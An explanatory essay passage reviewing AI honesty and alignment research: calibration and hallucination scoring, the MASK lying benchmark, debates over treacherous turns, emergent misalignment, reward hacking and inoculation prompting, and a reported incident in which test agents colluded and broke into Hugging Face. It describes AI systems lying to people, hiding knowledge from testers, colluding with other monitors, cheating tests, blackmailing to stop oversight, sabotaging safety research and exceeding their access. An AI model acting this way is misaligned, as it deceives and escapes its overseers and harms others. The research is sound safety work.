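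Honesty research can also have side effects. Hendrycks and Woodside write that they chose honesty over truthfulness to avoid capabilities externalities, but they concede that lie detection could uncover hidden knowledge in a model and help developers draw out more advanced functions. They suggest researchers may avoid this by studying a model's concept of truth instead of querying its knowledge.

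### How researchers score calibration

A common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps with more weight on larger groups:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here N is the total number of answers, nₘ is the number in group m, accₘ is the share of those that are correct, and confₘ is the model's average confidence in them. The table shows results for a model that answered 100 questions.

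| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 (75%) | 0.15 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 (60%) | 0 |

Suppose a model reports 90% confidence in 60% of its answers but gets only 75% of those right, and its confidence matches its accuracy on the rest. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the weighted average gap between confidence and accuracy, is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. Its developers could bring this to zero by having the model report 75% wherever it now reports 90%, without changing any of its answers. Many calibration methods likewise adjust only the confidence of a finished model, which is why Hendrycks and Woodside expect calibration research not to affect general capabilities by default.

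The Brier score, another common measure, is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. If a model always states the same confidence c and is right in a share a of cases, its score is (c − a)² + a(1 − a). The first term measures calibration error, and the second depends only on accuracy.

| Model | Confidence | Right | ECE | Brier score |
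|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows little, well calibrated | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |
| Knows more, overconfident | 99% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.098 |

The overconfident model gets the better Brier score because it is more accurate. A team could therefore report progress on this supposed safety measure after making its model more capable but less well calibrated. For this reason, Hendrycks and Woodside warn against using the Brier score as the main summary of calibration, and say that most ML researchers already measure calibration separately.

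### Knowing when to override a system

Hendrycks and colleagues link calibration to catastrophe because they worry that people who can't tell when to override a system will cede too much control to it. Hendrycks and Woodside compare the problem to uncalibrated dials in a chemical plant, whose warnings workers learn to ignore.

Suppose a shutdown at the plant costs $10,000 and an accident costs $1 million. The operator should stop the plant whenever the chance of an accident is above 1%. If the system reports 0.5% when the true chance is 5%, she will keep the plant running at an expected cost of $50,000.

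Hendrycks and Woodside give another reason, which doesn't involve an operator. Philosophers disagree about many moral questions, so a learned proxy for human values should be uncertain about them. A powerful system that optimised such a proxy would be less likely to push the world towards an outcome of dubious value.

They also list the objection that calibration only helps operators and inspectors and doesn't reduce the hazards in the model itself. They rate the importance of calibration at two dots and honesty at three. But calibration affects outcomes more directly than a better safety culture does, because people use the model's stated confidence to make decisions, and those decisions affect the outcome. Researchers could test the benefit by giving one group of operators corrected confidences and another group uncorrected ones, then counting the dangerous actions each group let through.

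The same experiment might also show that operators who learn they can trust a system's confidence check it less and rely on it in untested situations, which would be a harm. Hendrycks and colleagues consider calibration more challenging on data unlike the training data.

Rare disasters are harder to assess. People would want the chance of a catastrophe to be far below 1%. Testers need about three million trials without a failure to be 95% sure that a failure rate is no higher than one in a million. The expected calibration error (ECE) helps little here because it is an average. If a system is wildly overconfident about ten predictions in a million and perfectly calibrated on the rest, those ten add at most 0.00001 to its ECE.

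A system with a reason to misstate its confidence can do so and still be perfectly calibrated. Suppose 1% of the plans it reviews are dangerous, and it knows which ones. If it reports a 1% chance of danger for every plan, its ECE is zero, but its reports don't help people decide which plans to stop. Its Brier score does reflect this failure, at 0.0099 compared with zero for a system that correctly identifies every dangerous plan. But a system that had no idea which plans were dangerous would also score 0.0099 by giving the same reports. No score based only on reports and outcomes can distinguish ignorance from concealment, so calibration can't replace honesty.

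### Why models guess

Developers have unintentionally rewarded language models for hiding their uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical account of hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI. In the opening example, the researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

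The first cause lies in pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. They prove that, under certain conditions, a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its rate of misjudgements. Birthdays, for example, have no pattern for a model to learn, so it can't judge a date it never saw. The number of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how many others never appeared. If 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

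Good calibration does not prevent these errors. Pretraining tends to make a model calibrated, because if the model systematically gave some statements too much probability, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, argued that good text predictors should hallucinate even under ideal conditions. Calibration here describes the probabilities the model gives to pieces of text, so a model can spread its probability sensibly over 365 dates and still state one of them as fact. To avoid the error, it has to express its doubt, for instance by answering "I don't know".

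Later training could teach a model to admit when it doesn't know an answer, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so even a random guess at a birthday, with an expected score of 1/365, is better than saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, might give partial credit. They also cite OpenAI's results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

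Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the probability of being right is p, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (the paper prints 2, which doesn't fit its formula) and 9 points at 0.9. The table shows the expected score for answering.

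| Chance of being right | Usual grading | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

Under the usual grading, a model gains by answering in every row. At a threshold of 0.75, it should answer only in the bottom two rows. Testers could vary the threshold and check whether the model stops answering at the right point, without asking it for a percentage.

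Kalai and colleagues want this scoring in the main benchmarks, such as the programming test SWE-bench, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence while dozens of other tests reward guessing. Companies have good commercial reasons to reduce fabrication, since it can harm their customers. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* mentions lawyers who had to pay a $5,000 fine after citing cases that didn't exist. But a company that trains its model to admit ignorance will fall behind on leaderboards that reward guessing. Changing the shared tests is therefore useful work that no single company has much reason to do, and it fits well with the program's emphasis on benchmarks and standards.

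The new scoring would help less with a system that conceals what it knows. Such a system could answer "I don't know" whenever revealing its knowledge would alarm people, and testers would mistake the concealment for ignorance.

### Scientist AI

Calibration matters most directly to existential risk if a machine's estimate of danger determines what other machines may do. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose such a system, which they call Scientist AI. They fear that AI agents, which plan and act to achieve goals, could escape human control once they surpass human abilities. Scientist AI would have no goals to pursue in the world. Its world model would generate theories to explain the data, and another part would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

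It could help human scientists, or help people build more advanced AI more safely. As a guardrail for AI agents, it would work in three steps:

1. An agent proposes an action.
2. Scientist AI estimates the probability of various harms if the agent carries it out.
3. If a probability is above the limit that people have set, the guardrail blocks the action.

Suppose people will accept a one in 10,000 chance of serious harm, and the true chance for some action is one in 1,000. A well-calibrated guardrail blocks the action, but an overconfident one that estimates the chance at one in 100,000 lets it through. The guardrail's estimate directly determines whether the action is blocked, so the objection that calibration only advises an operator, who may ignore it, does not apply here.

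Bengio and colleagues also try to remove any reason for the system to misstate its estimates. They would train it on an objective whose only best solution is the correct probabilities, and which doesn't depend on what happens in the world after it answers. A forecast can still influence the event it predicts, as when a prediction about an election changes how people vote. To prevent this, they would ask the system what would happen in an imagined world where Scientist AI doesn't exist or has no effect. They expect more computing power to bring the system closer to the correct probabilities. Current systems, according to evidence they cite, instead become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power.

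This was a research plan, so the promised safety depended on whether anyone could build the system as described. As with reward models, an agent that searches through enough plans will tend to find ones that are more dangerous than the guardrail estimates, even if the guardrail's estimates are right on average. The research plan includes defences against attacks and unfamiliar conditions, but they would have to work against agents that may be very capable.

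The Scientist AI proposal gives calibrated prediction a central role in preventing catastrophe, but it offers less support for the continuity argument. Adjusting a chatbot's confidence from 90% to 75% doesn't give it the design meant to keep Scientist AI honest. Research on how neural networks represent uncertainty seems more likely to carry over, since Bengio and colleagues would build on current probabilistic deep learning.

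### Telling a lie from a mistake

To show that a model lied, researchers have to find out what it believed. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggested looking for this in a model's internal representations, citing 2022 work by Collin Burns and colleagues on discovering "latent truth" in language models. Both Hendrycks and Mazeika later helped build the Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge (MASK) benchmark, which infers a model's beliefs from its answers. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief in order to get someone to accept it as true.

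The benchmark has 1,500 examples, of which 500 are private so that researchers can check whether developers have fitted their models to the public ones. Each example concerns a checkable fact, and the test goes as follows:

1. Researchers give the model a "pressure prompt", written by a person, in which a false statement would serve some purpose.
2. In separate conversations, they ask about the same fact three times without pressure. For yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions.
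3. A second language model works out which value of the fact each answer implies, and a program compares the values.

A test might use the 2020 US poverty rate, which was 11.4%, with a pressure prompt that asks the model to write a press statement from an official who wants the rate to look lower. The model has lied if it answers 11.4% to the neutral questions but writes 4% in the statement. If it answers 4% everywhere, it is honest but inaccurate. When the neutral answers disagree with one another, Ren and colleagues record that the model has no belief. They don't count these cases or evasive answers as lies.

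*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) summarises the six kinds of pressure prompt. Some ask the model to invent statistics, write disinformation or continue a draft that contains falsehoods. Others test whether it will repeat an earlier lie, misreport a well-known fact or misinform a user about facts it was given privately. Ren and colleagues left out silly or obviously fictional requests. They also avoided ones that present "new evidence", since these might change the model's belief instead of tempting it to lie.

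Two checks suggest that the method measures something real. On 150 examples, human labels agreed with the automated result 86.4% of the time. Ren and colleagues also took GPT-4o out of its role after each reply and asked whether the reply was true. Its answers matched their labels in 83.6% of cases. That is good agreement for a new kind of measurement, but labelling errors could easily explain a small difference between two models.

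### Whether larger models lie less

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, all from early 2025 or before. Of the ten whose lie rates they list together, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6% of the examples, compared with 44.5% for GPT-4o, 53.5% for DeepSeek-V3 and 63% for Grok 2. None of the leading models they compared was openly honest in more than 46% of cases, because many of the replies that weren't lies were evasive. The rates were broadly similar across the six kinds of prompt.

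A comparison of 27 models found that the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of 0.873 with accuracy and −0.599 with honesty. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are reversed. Models trained with more computing power therefore tended to be more accurate but, by this measure, less honest.

The negative figure may overstate how much less honest larger models are. Larger models have consistent beliefs more often, and a model is only counted as lying when it contradicts a belief it has. Suppose a small model has beliefs about half the facts and lies about 60% of those, so it lies about 30% of all the facts. A larger model has beliefs about 90% of the facts and lies about 40% of those, or 36% of the total. The larger model looks less honest even though it lies less often when it has a belief. It is safer to conclude that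 scale didn't eliminate lying than that scale caused it.

Hendrycks and Woodside wrote in 2022 that there was little evidence of honesty improving with general capabilities, and that dishonesty might become more workable as models get better at it. If ordinary progress doesn't make models honest, somebody has to work on honesty specifically.

Simple remedies made models more honest but didn't stop them from lying. Ren and colleagues added an instruction to be honest, which raised the honesty score of Llama-2-7B by 12.2% and that of the larger Llama-2-13B by 8.8%. They also recorded how each model's activations differed between prompts for honest and dishonest answers, then trained the model to shift its activations towards the honest side. This raised the scores by 6.6% and 13.1% respectively. Both models were small and already old.

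### Fabrication and strategic deception

Models lie in MASK's tests, but many of these lies serve the person who wrote the prompt. A treacherous turn requires a system to deceive its operators for its own ends. The false birthday differs from both because the model had no real belief to hide. The table compares these three kinds of falsehood.

| | Fabrication | Lying on request | Strategic deception |
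|---|---|---|---|
| What the model believes | Nothing definite | The truth | The truth |
| Why the answer is false | Training rewarded guesses | The prompt calls for it | The truth would hinder the system's goal |
| Effect of credit for "I don't know" | Removes the reward for guessing | Little, since the model knows the answer | Little, for the same reason |
| What neutral questions reveal | No stable belief | Usually the belief | The belief, if the system answers honestly |

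The table suggests that curing fabrication would not reduce strategic deception. Threshold scoring changes which response scores best only when a model is unsure. A system that is 99% sure of an answer can give it in every exam and still lie to conceal it from its operators when it matters. The results on scale also suggest this, since the models' knowledge improved greatly without a matching gain in honesty. Ren and colleagues report that most leading models score well on truthfulness benchmarks but lie readily on MASK.

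Some evidence suggests that confident guesses and strategic lies have a common cause. In both cases, training may reward the answer that satisfies a grader over the one that reflects what the model believes. A developer who stopped rewarding confident guesses would remove one source of this behaviour. Ren and colleagues also found signs of a general disposition towards honesty. They asked models to choose between outcomes, such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report, to estimate how much each model valued honesty. Models that valued it more lied less on the MASK benchmark, with a correlation of −0.519 on the weaker of two versions of the measure. If everyday training can strengthen this disposition, it might also make strategic lies less likely.

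But the disposition shows up in stated choices and in lies on request, and we can't infer from either how a system would behave if honesty threatened a goal of its own. There are early examples of lies that serve a task, including one that OpenAI documented and Ren and colleagues recall. GPT-4 tried to get a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep machines out, by pretending to have impaired vision. Neither better knowledge nor permission to say "I don't know" would have prevented this.

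This evidence favors separate mechanisms, but an experiment could test the question directly. Researchers could train two copies of a model, one with the usual grading and one with penalties for confident errors, and run both through MASK. They could then give both copies tasks that are easier to finish by deceiving a supervisor. If the penalized copy fabricated less and also deceived less, that would be some evidence that work on everyday fabrication helps against strategic deception. If it fabricated less but deceived just as often, that claim would fail for this training method.

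Even a good result would not rule out consistent lying. Ren and colleagues define a model's belief by its answers when it isn't under pressure, so a system that gave the same false answer in every setting would count as honest and mistaken, even if it were lying. Internal tests of the kind Hendrycks and Mazeika had in mind could in principle catch it, because they don't depend on the system's cooperation. Hendrycks and Woodside list, among other criticisms, that such tools were very fragile and that future models aware of their situation might get around them.

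They also warn that, even with perfect lie detection, developers who keep only the models that are both powerful and honest might end up with models that tend to seek power without knowing it. An operator who asked such a system about its plans could get an answer that was sincere and reassuring but false.

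## Whether present failures and future catastrophes are the same kind of failure

Redwood's classifier, EleutherAI's quirky models and the chatbots that lied on the MASK benchmark could not have taken control from the people testing them. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, think this makes such experiments a poor guide to systems that could. They doubt that a future catastrophe would be a kind of failure people can already study, and they expect methods that work on weak systems to fail on strong ones.

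### Problems that appear late

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, which first appeared in June 2022, Yudkowsky lists his reasons for pessimism about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI whose abilities are at least as broad as a person's. Near the end, he writes that the lethal problems "don't show up in qualitatively the same way" in work on getting today's software to function and keeping today's robotic cars from hitting anyone.

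Yudkowsky's main example is a system that behaves well in order to deceive its programmers. Such a system has to understand that people are judging it, which a weak system doesn't. He roughly estimates that around half of a superintelligence's alignment problems would first appear even later than this one, since without other information we can guess that it is about average in how early it appears. Some might appear only at the very end. For example, a system can't seriously consider killing its operators and taking over until it could succeed.

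Researchers can try to produce the late problems early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky agrees that this helps, provided they foresee every problem, reproduce it, and find a solution that also works on the real one. If researchers had an independent 90% chance of doing all this for each of five late problems, they would deal with all five only about 59% of the time. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a few good laboratory results don't reassure him.

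He also expects abilities to generalise further than good conduct. Like Steinhardt in 2015, he argues that training corrects false beliefs more readily than wrong goals, because a wrong goal may match what people want in every training case and differ only outside training.

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares describes an imaginary company, OpenMind, that trains its systems in games and simulations. The systems follow instructions in plain English, let certain characters switch them off and answer moral questions well, so the company concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system becomes good at subjects far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering, which Soares calls a "sharp left turn". The system's reasoning carries over to the new subjects because accurate reasoning follows the same rules everywhere, but its willingness to be switched off doesn't, because being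 switched off would get in the way of almost any goal.

Soares's evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and the apes evolved hunger and sexual desire, which helped them do so. When their descendants became clever enough to understand reproduction, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms to prevent it. This is a single case, and natural selection has no foresight. Soares himself writes that people who anticipate the difficulty have a better chance than natural selection had.

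In a follow-up post that July, he applied the argument to particular research plans, including one to train truthful AI. He agreed that truthfulness would be good, but asked why it would be more likely than other good properties to survive the turn. He thought nobody knew how to build a very capable system that would reliably keep making diamonds, and diamond is much easier to define than truth. He also thought that tools for reading a model's knowledge might fail just when people needed them, if the system began to think in new concepts. He still strongly supported more work on such tools. But he complained that hardly anyone was working on the central problem, which he considered difficult but within the normal range for science.

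### Before and After

Late problems are more frightening because people can't learn from them. Yudkowsky believes that with unlimited retries, researchers would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked. But a failure that kills everyone leaves nobody to try again, so researchers have to succeed on what he calls the first critical try.

Yudkowsky and Soares made this argument central to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, they divide the development of AI into two periods: Before any AI can kill everyone or resist correction, and After at least one can. Researchers need methods that will work After, but they can only test them Before.

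Present and future failures differ in the options open to the system. The supplement gives the example of testing a colleague, Bob, as mock dictator of a town before making him dictator of your country. He would probably behave well because the townspeople could still beat him up and deny him the job, so you would learn little about what he would do with an army.

Researchers could instead trick an AI into thinking it had a real chance to take over, and train it not to use that chance. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only on systems weak enough to be fooled. The training would still have to work on a system that could tell a real chance from a fake one.

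They also use an example from physics to warn that extensive evidence from one set of conditions may be a poor guide to another. Newton's laws had worked for centuries, but they fail near the speed of light. The only hints beforehand were small anomalies, such as an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit.

### Whether gradual progress gives more than one chance

A Lawfare review argued that the book's thesis depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. The third question matters most for the continuity argument because a long series of smaller failures would give people time to learn.

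*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, by an alignment researcher, argues that if models were becoming more inclined to secretly pursue their own goals, people should see a series of increasingly serious incidents. Abilities have grown quickly but steadily, and developers deploy each new model in the real world. For no such series to appear, every generation would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else, which the researcher considers possible but very unlikely.

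A commenter replied that steady progress doesn't remove the gap between situations where people can observe failures and learn from them and situations where "failure kills the observer". However gradually AI crosses that gap, they said, conclusions drawn from the first kind of situation must still hold in the second. The researcher answered that nobody has to make this leap all at once. Each generation of models poses problems slightly harder than the last, so people extend what they know one step at a time.

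Another commenter described a case in which small steps wouldn't help. Suppose that deceptive systems can reliably hide above some level of ability, X, but can take over only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers could then study deceptive systems only below X. The methods they developed would have to keep working all the way up to Y, with no further visible failures to learn from. This could happen without any sudden jump in ability, but systems between X and Y would have to wait, perhaps for a later generation to act, and the researcher doubts that they would care so much about their successors.

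The researcher also complains that no experiment could change Yudkowsky's and Soares's minds, since every experiment takes place Before. Soares anticipated this charge in 2022. He said he would not be reassured by a language model answering moral questions as well as it answers other questions, and he expected systems to improve on alignment tests before the sharp left turn, giving people a false sense of security. A better scientific understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could seeing AI pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, but he couldn't say which thresholds.

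One commenter proposed a clearer test, in which developers would first get today's models to almost never fail at safety tasks within their abilities, including not lying in their reasoning and not deleting users' code. The commenter said that success would change some expectations, though probably not the overall conclusion. This reverses the continuity argument by treating unreliable present models as a reason to distrust developers with the harder case. Making those models reliable would remove that reason but leave others.

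### The program's case against reasoning from unlimited ability

Hendrycks and Woodside object to what they call asymptotic reasoning, which means imagining that one quantity grows without limit and asking what follows. For example, a critic might dismiss a safety measure because it would fail against an infinitely powerful adversary. They find such thought experiments useful up to a point, but object when only the attacker improves, because developers can use the same advances to build better monitors, filters and lie detectors. The outcome depends on which side is ahead and which is improving faster.

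They apply this to proxy gaming. Measures tend to break down when somebody optimises them, but other forces can limit the damage. For example, large companies sometimes behave badly in pursuit of profit, but in many countries they don't hire hitmen to kill rival executives, because governments would punish them.

Hendrycks and Woodside also argue that, although extinction either happens or does not, its probability can be lowered by degrees, and measures that make harmful behaviour harder can do this without preventing every failure. They add that researchers who start from a finished superintelligence ignore the chance to build safety into the weaker systems that come first, as well as the danger from AI that exceeds people only in some fields, such as designing biological weapons.

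The argument about quantity is sound, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's or Soares's objection. Neither demands certainty. Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and Soares calls the pursuit of provable guarantees silly. They also want to lower the probability of catastrophe, but they doubt that a better image classifier or anomaly detector lowers it by much.

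The argument about improving defences is more relevant, but it depends on no system being far more intelligent than all others. Hendrycks and Woodside say they don't expect people to be able to restrain such a system, so they consider it extremely important that none should exist. Their comparison with the law has the same limit. Tax rules have loopholes, while a judge can apply a flexible standard such as "good faith" to a trick that nobody foresaw, but only if the judge isn't much less intelligent than the person playing the trick.

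Soares expects one team to build a system that can threaten the whole world more or less by itself. If he is right, the reply fails by its own standard. Reliability research can't guarantee that no team will get that far ahead, because the size of a team's lead also depends on competition, secrecy and how fast AI can improve AI.

Evenly matched systems might still not restrain one another. In one example from MIRI's list, a system that secretly wants paperclips checks the designs of one that secretly wants staples, and the designer could offer the checker half the universe in return for approval. Hendrycks and Woodside treat collusion as a serious concern and suggest that honesty research could make it less likely. Their defence would then rely on the most capable systems staying honest, which Soares doubts. Yudkowsky and Soares add that any scheme for AIs to police each other also has to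 work the first time it matters.

### Continuity of failure and continuity of remedy

Even if present and future failures are the same kind, today's remedies may not carry over to future systems. If the critics are right that the failures differ, the remedies may still carry over, since one remedy can help with two different kinds of failure. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Remedy carries over | Remedy does not carry over |
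|---|---|---|
| Same failure | Repairing a faulty test stops weak and strong models alike from exploiting that fault | A reviewer who catches a weak model's cheating may not recognise a stronger model's |
| Different failure | Restricting a system's permissions limits the harm from both a confused system and a scheming one | Better factual knowledge reduces mistakes but not lies |

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend the "principle of least privilege", an old engineering rule that a system should get only the access it needs for its task. This supports the program because limiting permissions is useful whether or not the critics are right about the nature of the failure, as long as the system can't escape the restriction.

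Since 2025, several teams have run experiments relevant to both kinds of continuity. They found fairly strong links between minor and serious misconduct, but their remedies often generalized less than they first appeared to.

### Insecure code and broad misconduct

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known result in 2025. They fine-tuned language models on programming examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. When asked about other subjects, some of the models praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. The affected models' score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, fell to 47.4%. The effect is now known as emergent misalignment.

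According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and it didn't arise in comparison groups where the training code was secure or the user wanted insecure code for teaching. The same flawed code therefore had different effects depending on what it implied about the assistant.

One explanation is that the training strengthens a character the model can already play. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for internal features that changed in four models. Features linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation became stronger, and some linked to safety became weaker. Adjusting single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. When the researchers searched a million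 web documents for the source of these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

This supports continuity of failure, because a fault that looks like poor workmanship can share a cause inside the model with much worse behaviour. However, the researchers caused the fault deliberately, and most of the resulting misconduct was in the models' written answers to questions.

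The first reports on remedies were encouraging. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), 35 training steps on correct health information cut a misaligned model's rate of bad answers to 0.5%. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a similarly quick recovery was largely due to differences in the length of the training answers. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly push models into misalignment and back.

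*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports a more serious problem. Mixing ordinary helpful conversations with the insecure code seemed to prevent the effect. The researchers then repeated the same questions but asked for the answers to be formatted as Python text, a format that resembled the insecure training examples.

| Model | Usual questions, up to 90% insecure code | Python format, 20% insecure code | Python format, 90% insecure code |
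|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The percentages are the shares of misaligned answers. A developer who ran only the usual test would have thought both models nearly cured.

The trigger can also be a topic. The team trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the team changed the prompt "I feel bored on a road trip" to mention a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of answers were misaligned. The hidden effect remained when training on the insecure code was followed by training on up to 10,000 good conversations. It also remained under the educational framing that had seemed harmless in the original study.

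The remedies covered fewer situations than the tests suggested. The models weren't hiding anything on purpose, and their abilities didn't leap between the two tests. This fits Soares's warning about alignment scores that give a false sense of security, but Hendrycks and Woodside can point out that the remedies also reduced misconduct when the trigger was present, and on their view a partial reduction counts as progress.

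### Cheating in training that spreads

Training on insecure code was an artificial starting point, but in November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect from reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward without doing the task. They trained models by reinforcement learning on programming tasks with flawed tests. The models that learned to cheat also faked good behaviour, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

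*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) independently repeated, with Llama 3.3 70B, a direct test of whether proxy gaming, one of the program's central problems, leads to anything worse. The researchers used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that a model could pass only by cheating. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. The researchers then gave the models other situations in which they could misbehave. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system for monitoring it. In another, an AI trading assistant could frame a colleague so that the firm would expand its role. Models that had learned to cheat behaved worse across these situations than models that hadn't.

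When the same model trained on tasks whose tests had no loopholes, it didn't learn to cheat or become more misaligned. This is probably the best evidence for the continuity argument from these experiments, because a developer who wants reliable code would fix the tests anyway.

Developers can't find every loophole, however, so MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The models still cheated in training, but the cheating no longer spread to other kinds of misconduct. Bluffing at poker doesn't make someone dishonest, because the rules allow it, and inoculation prompting seems to work for a similar reason. It was the most reliable remedy Anthropic tried, and the company has since used it in training commercial models.

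In Jose and Stastny's experiment, inoculated models scored about as well as models that had never learned to cheat, but Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes two small Qwen models that cheated almost every time when the prompt included an extra instruction and almost never once it was removed, and treats this as a success. But in tests by Dubiński and colleagues, inoculated models became misaligned again when a prompt merely resembled the inoculation, even if it meant the opposite. The problem was smaller but still present when the training examples came from the model itself or included its reasoning, as they would in much commercial training.

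Inoculation can also prevent the more dangerous misconduct without making today's models more reliable, although the continuity argument links these two aims. The model remains free to cheat on its training tasks, and a customer who just wants working code would rather stop that cheating. Repairing the tests serves both aims.

Jose and Stastny tested whether they could give a model the same protection in advance by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model seemed convinced, as it defended the idea under questioning and in debates and rated its own cheating more favourably. But after the same reinforcement learning, it was more misaligned than cheating models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the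 other models.

The documents worked better when they linked cheating to an ethical view with which the model had no earlier association. They did not break its existing association between cheating and being bad. A pessimist would expect this pattern, in which the model's agreement sounded sincere but didn't govern how the model developed under further training. But researchers obtained this result safely, Before, and could use it to avoid relying on such agreement.

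### Whether failures become purposeful or incoherent

Yudkowsky and Soares fear a system that consistently pursues the wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the failures of current models look like that. They gave each model the same question at least 30 times and split its errors into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same across attempts, as when the model always chooses the same wrong answer. Variance is the part that changes, as when the model picks a different wrong answer each time. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if a model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures have no consistent direction.

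The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors became. The pattern also appeared when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question, so it wasn't only because hard questions need longer reasoning.

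Size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but about as coherent or less so on the hardest ones, and that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the team trained small networks to imitate a program that looks for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks learned the right target faster than they learned to move towards it consistently.

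Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI may be more likely to cause something like an industrial accident than to consistently pursue a bad goal. If so, reliability engineers already have some of the right tools, such as averaging repeated answers. When the researchers did this with o4-mini, its variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged.

But error-incoherence is a proportion, so it can be higher even when the danger is lower. The table illustrates this with invented figures.

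| Model | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Larger | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 80% |
| Larger, average of eight answers | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 33% |

The larger model is more incoherent but better in every respect. Averaging eight copies removes most of its variance but none of its bias, so if the bias came from a harmful goal, the copies would agree on the harmful action. Averaging is also impractical when an action can't be undone.

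Hägele and colleagues mention a further limit. They believed their tasks had correct targets, so a model that pursued the target well would do what people wanted. They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias would dominate as models become more capable. Their results therefore give some reason to worry less about goals that arise by accident inside a model, and more reason to study reward hacking.

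### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, described their conduct in an August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. Around 700 joined the attack. METR judged that their main aim seemed to be to understand how the evaluation would score them, rather than to steal the answers.

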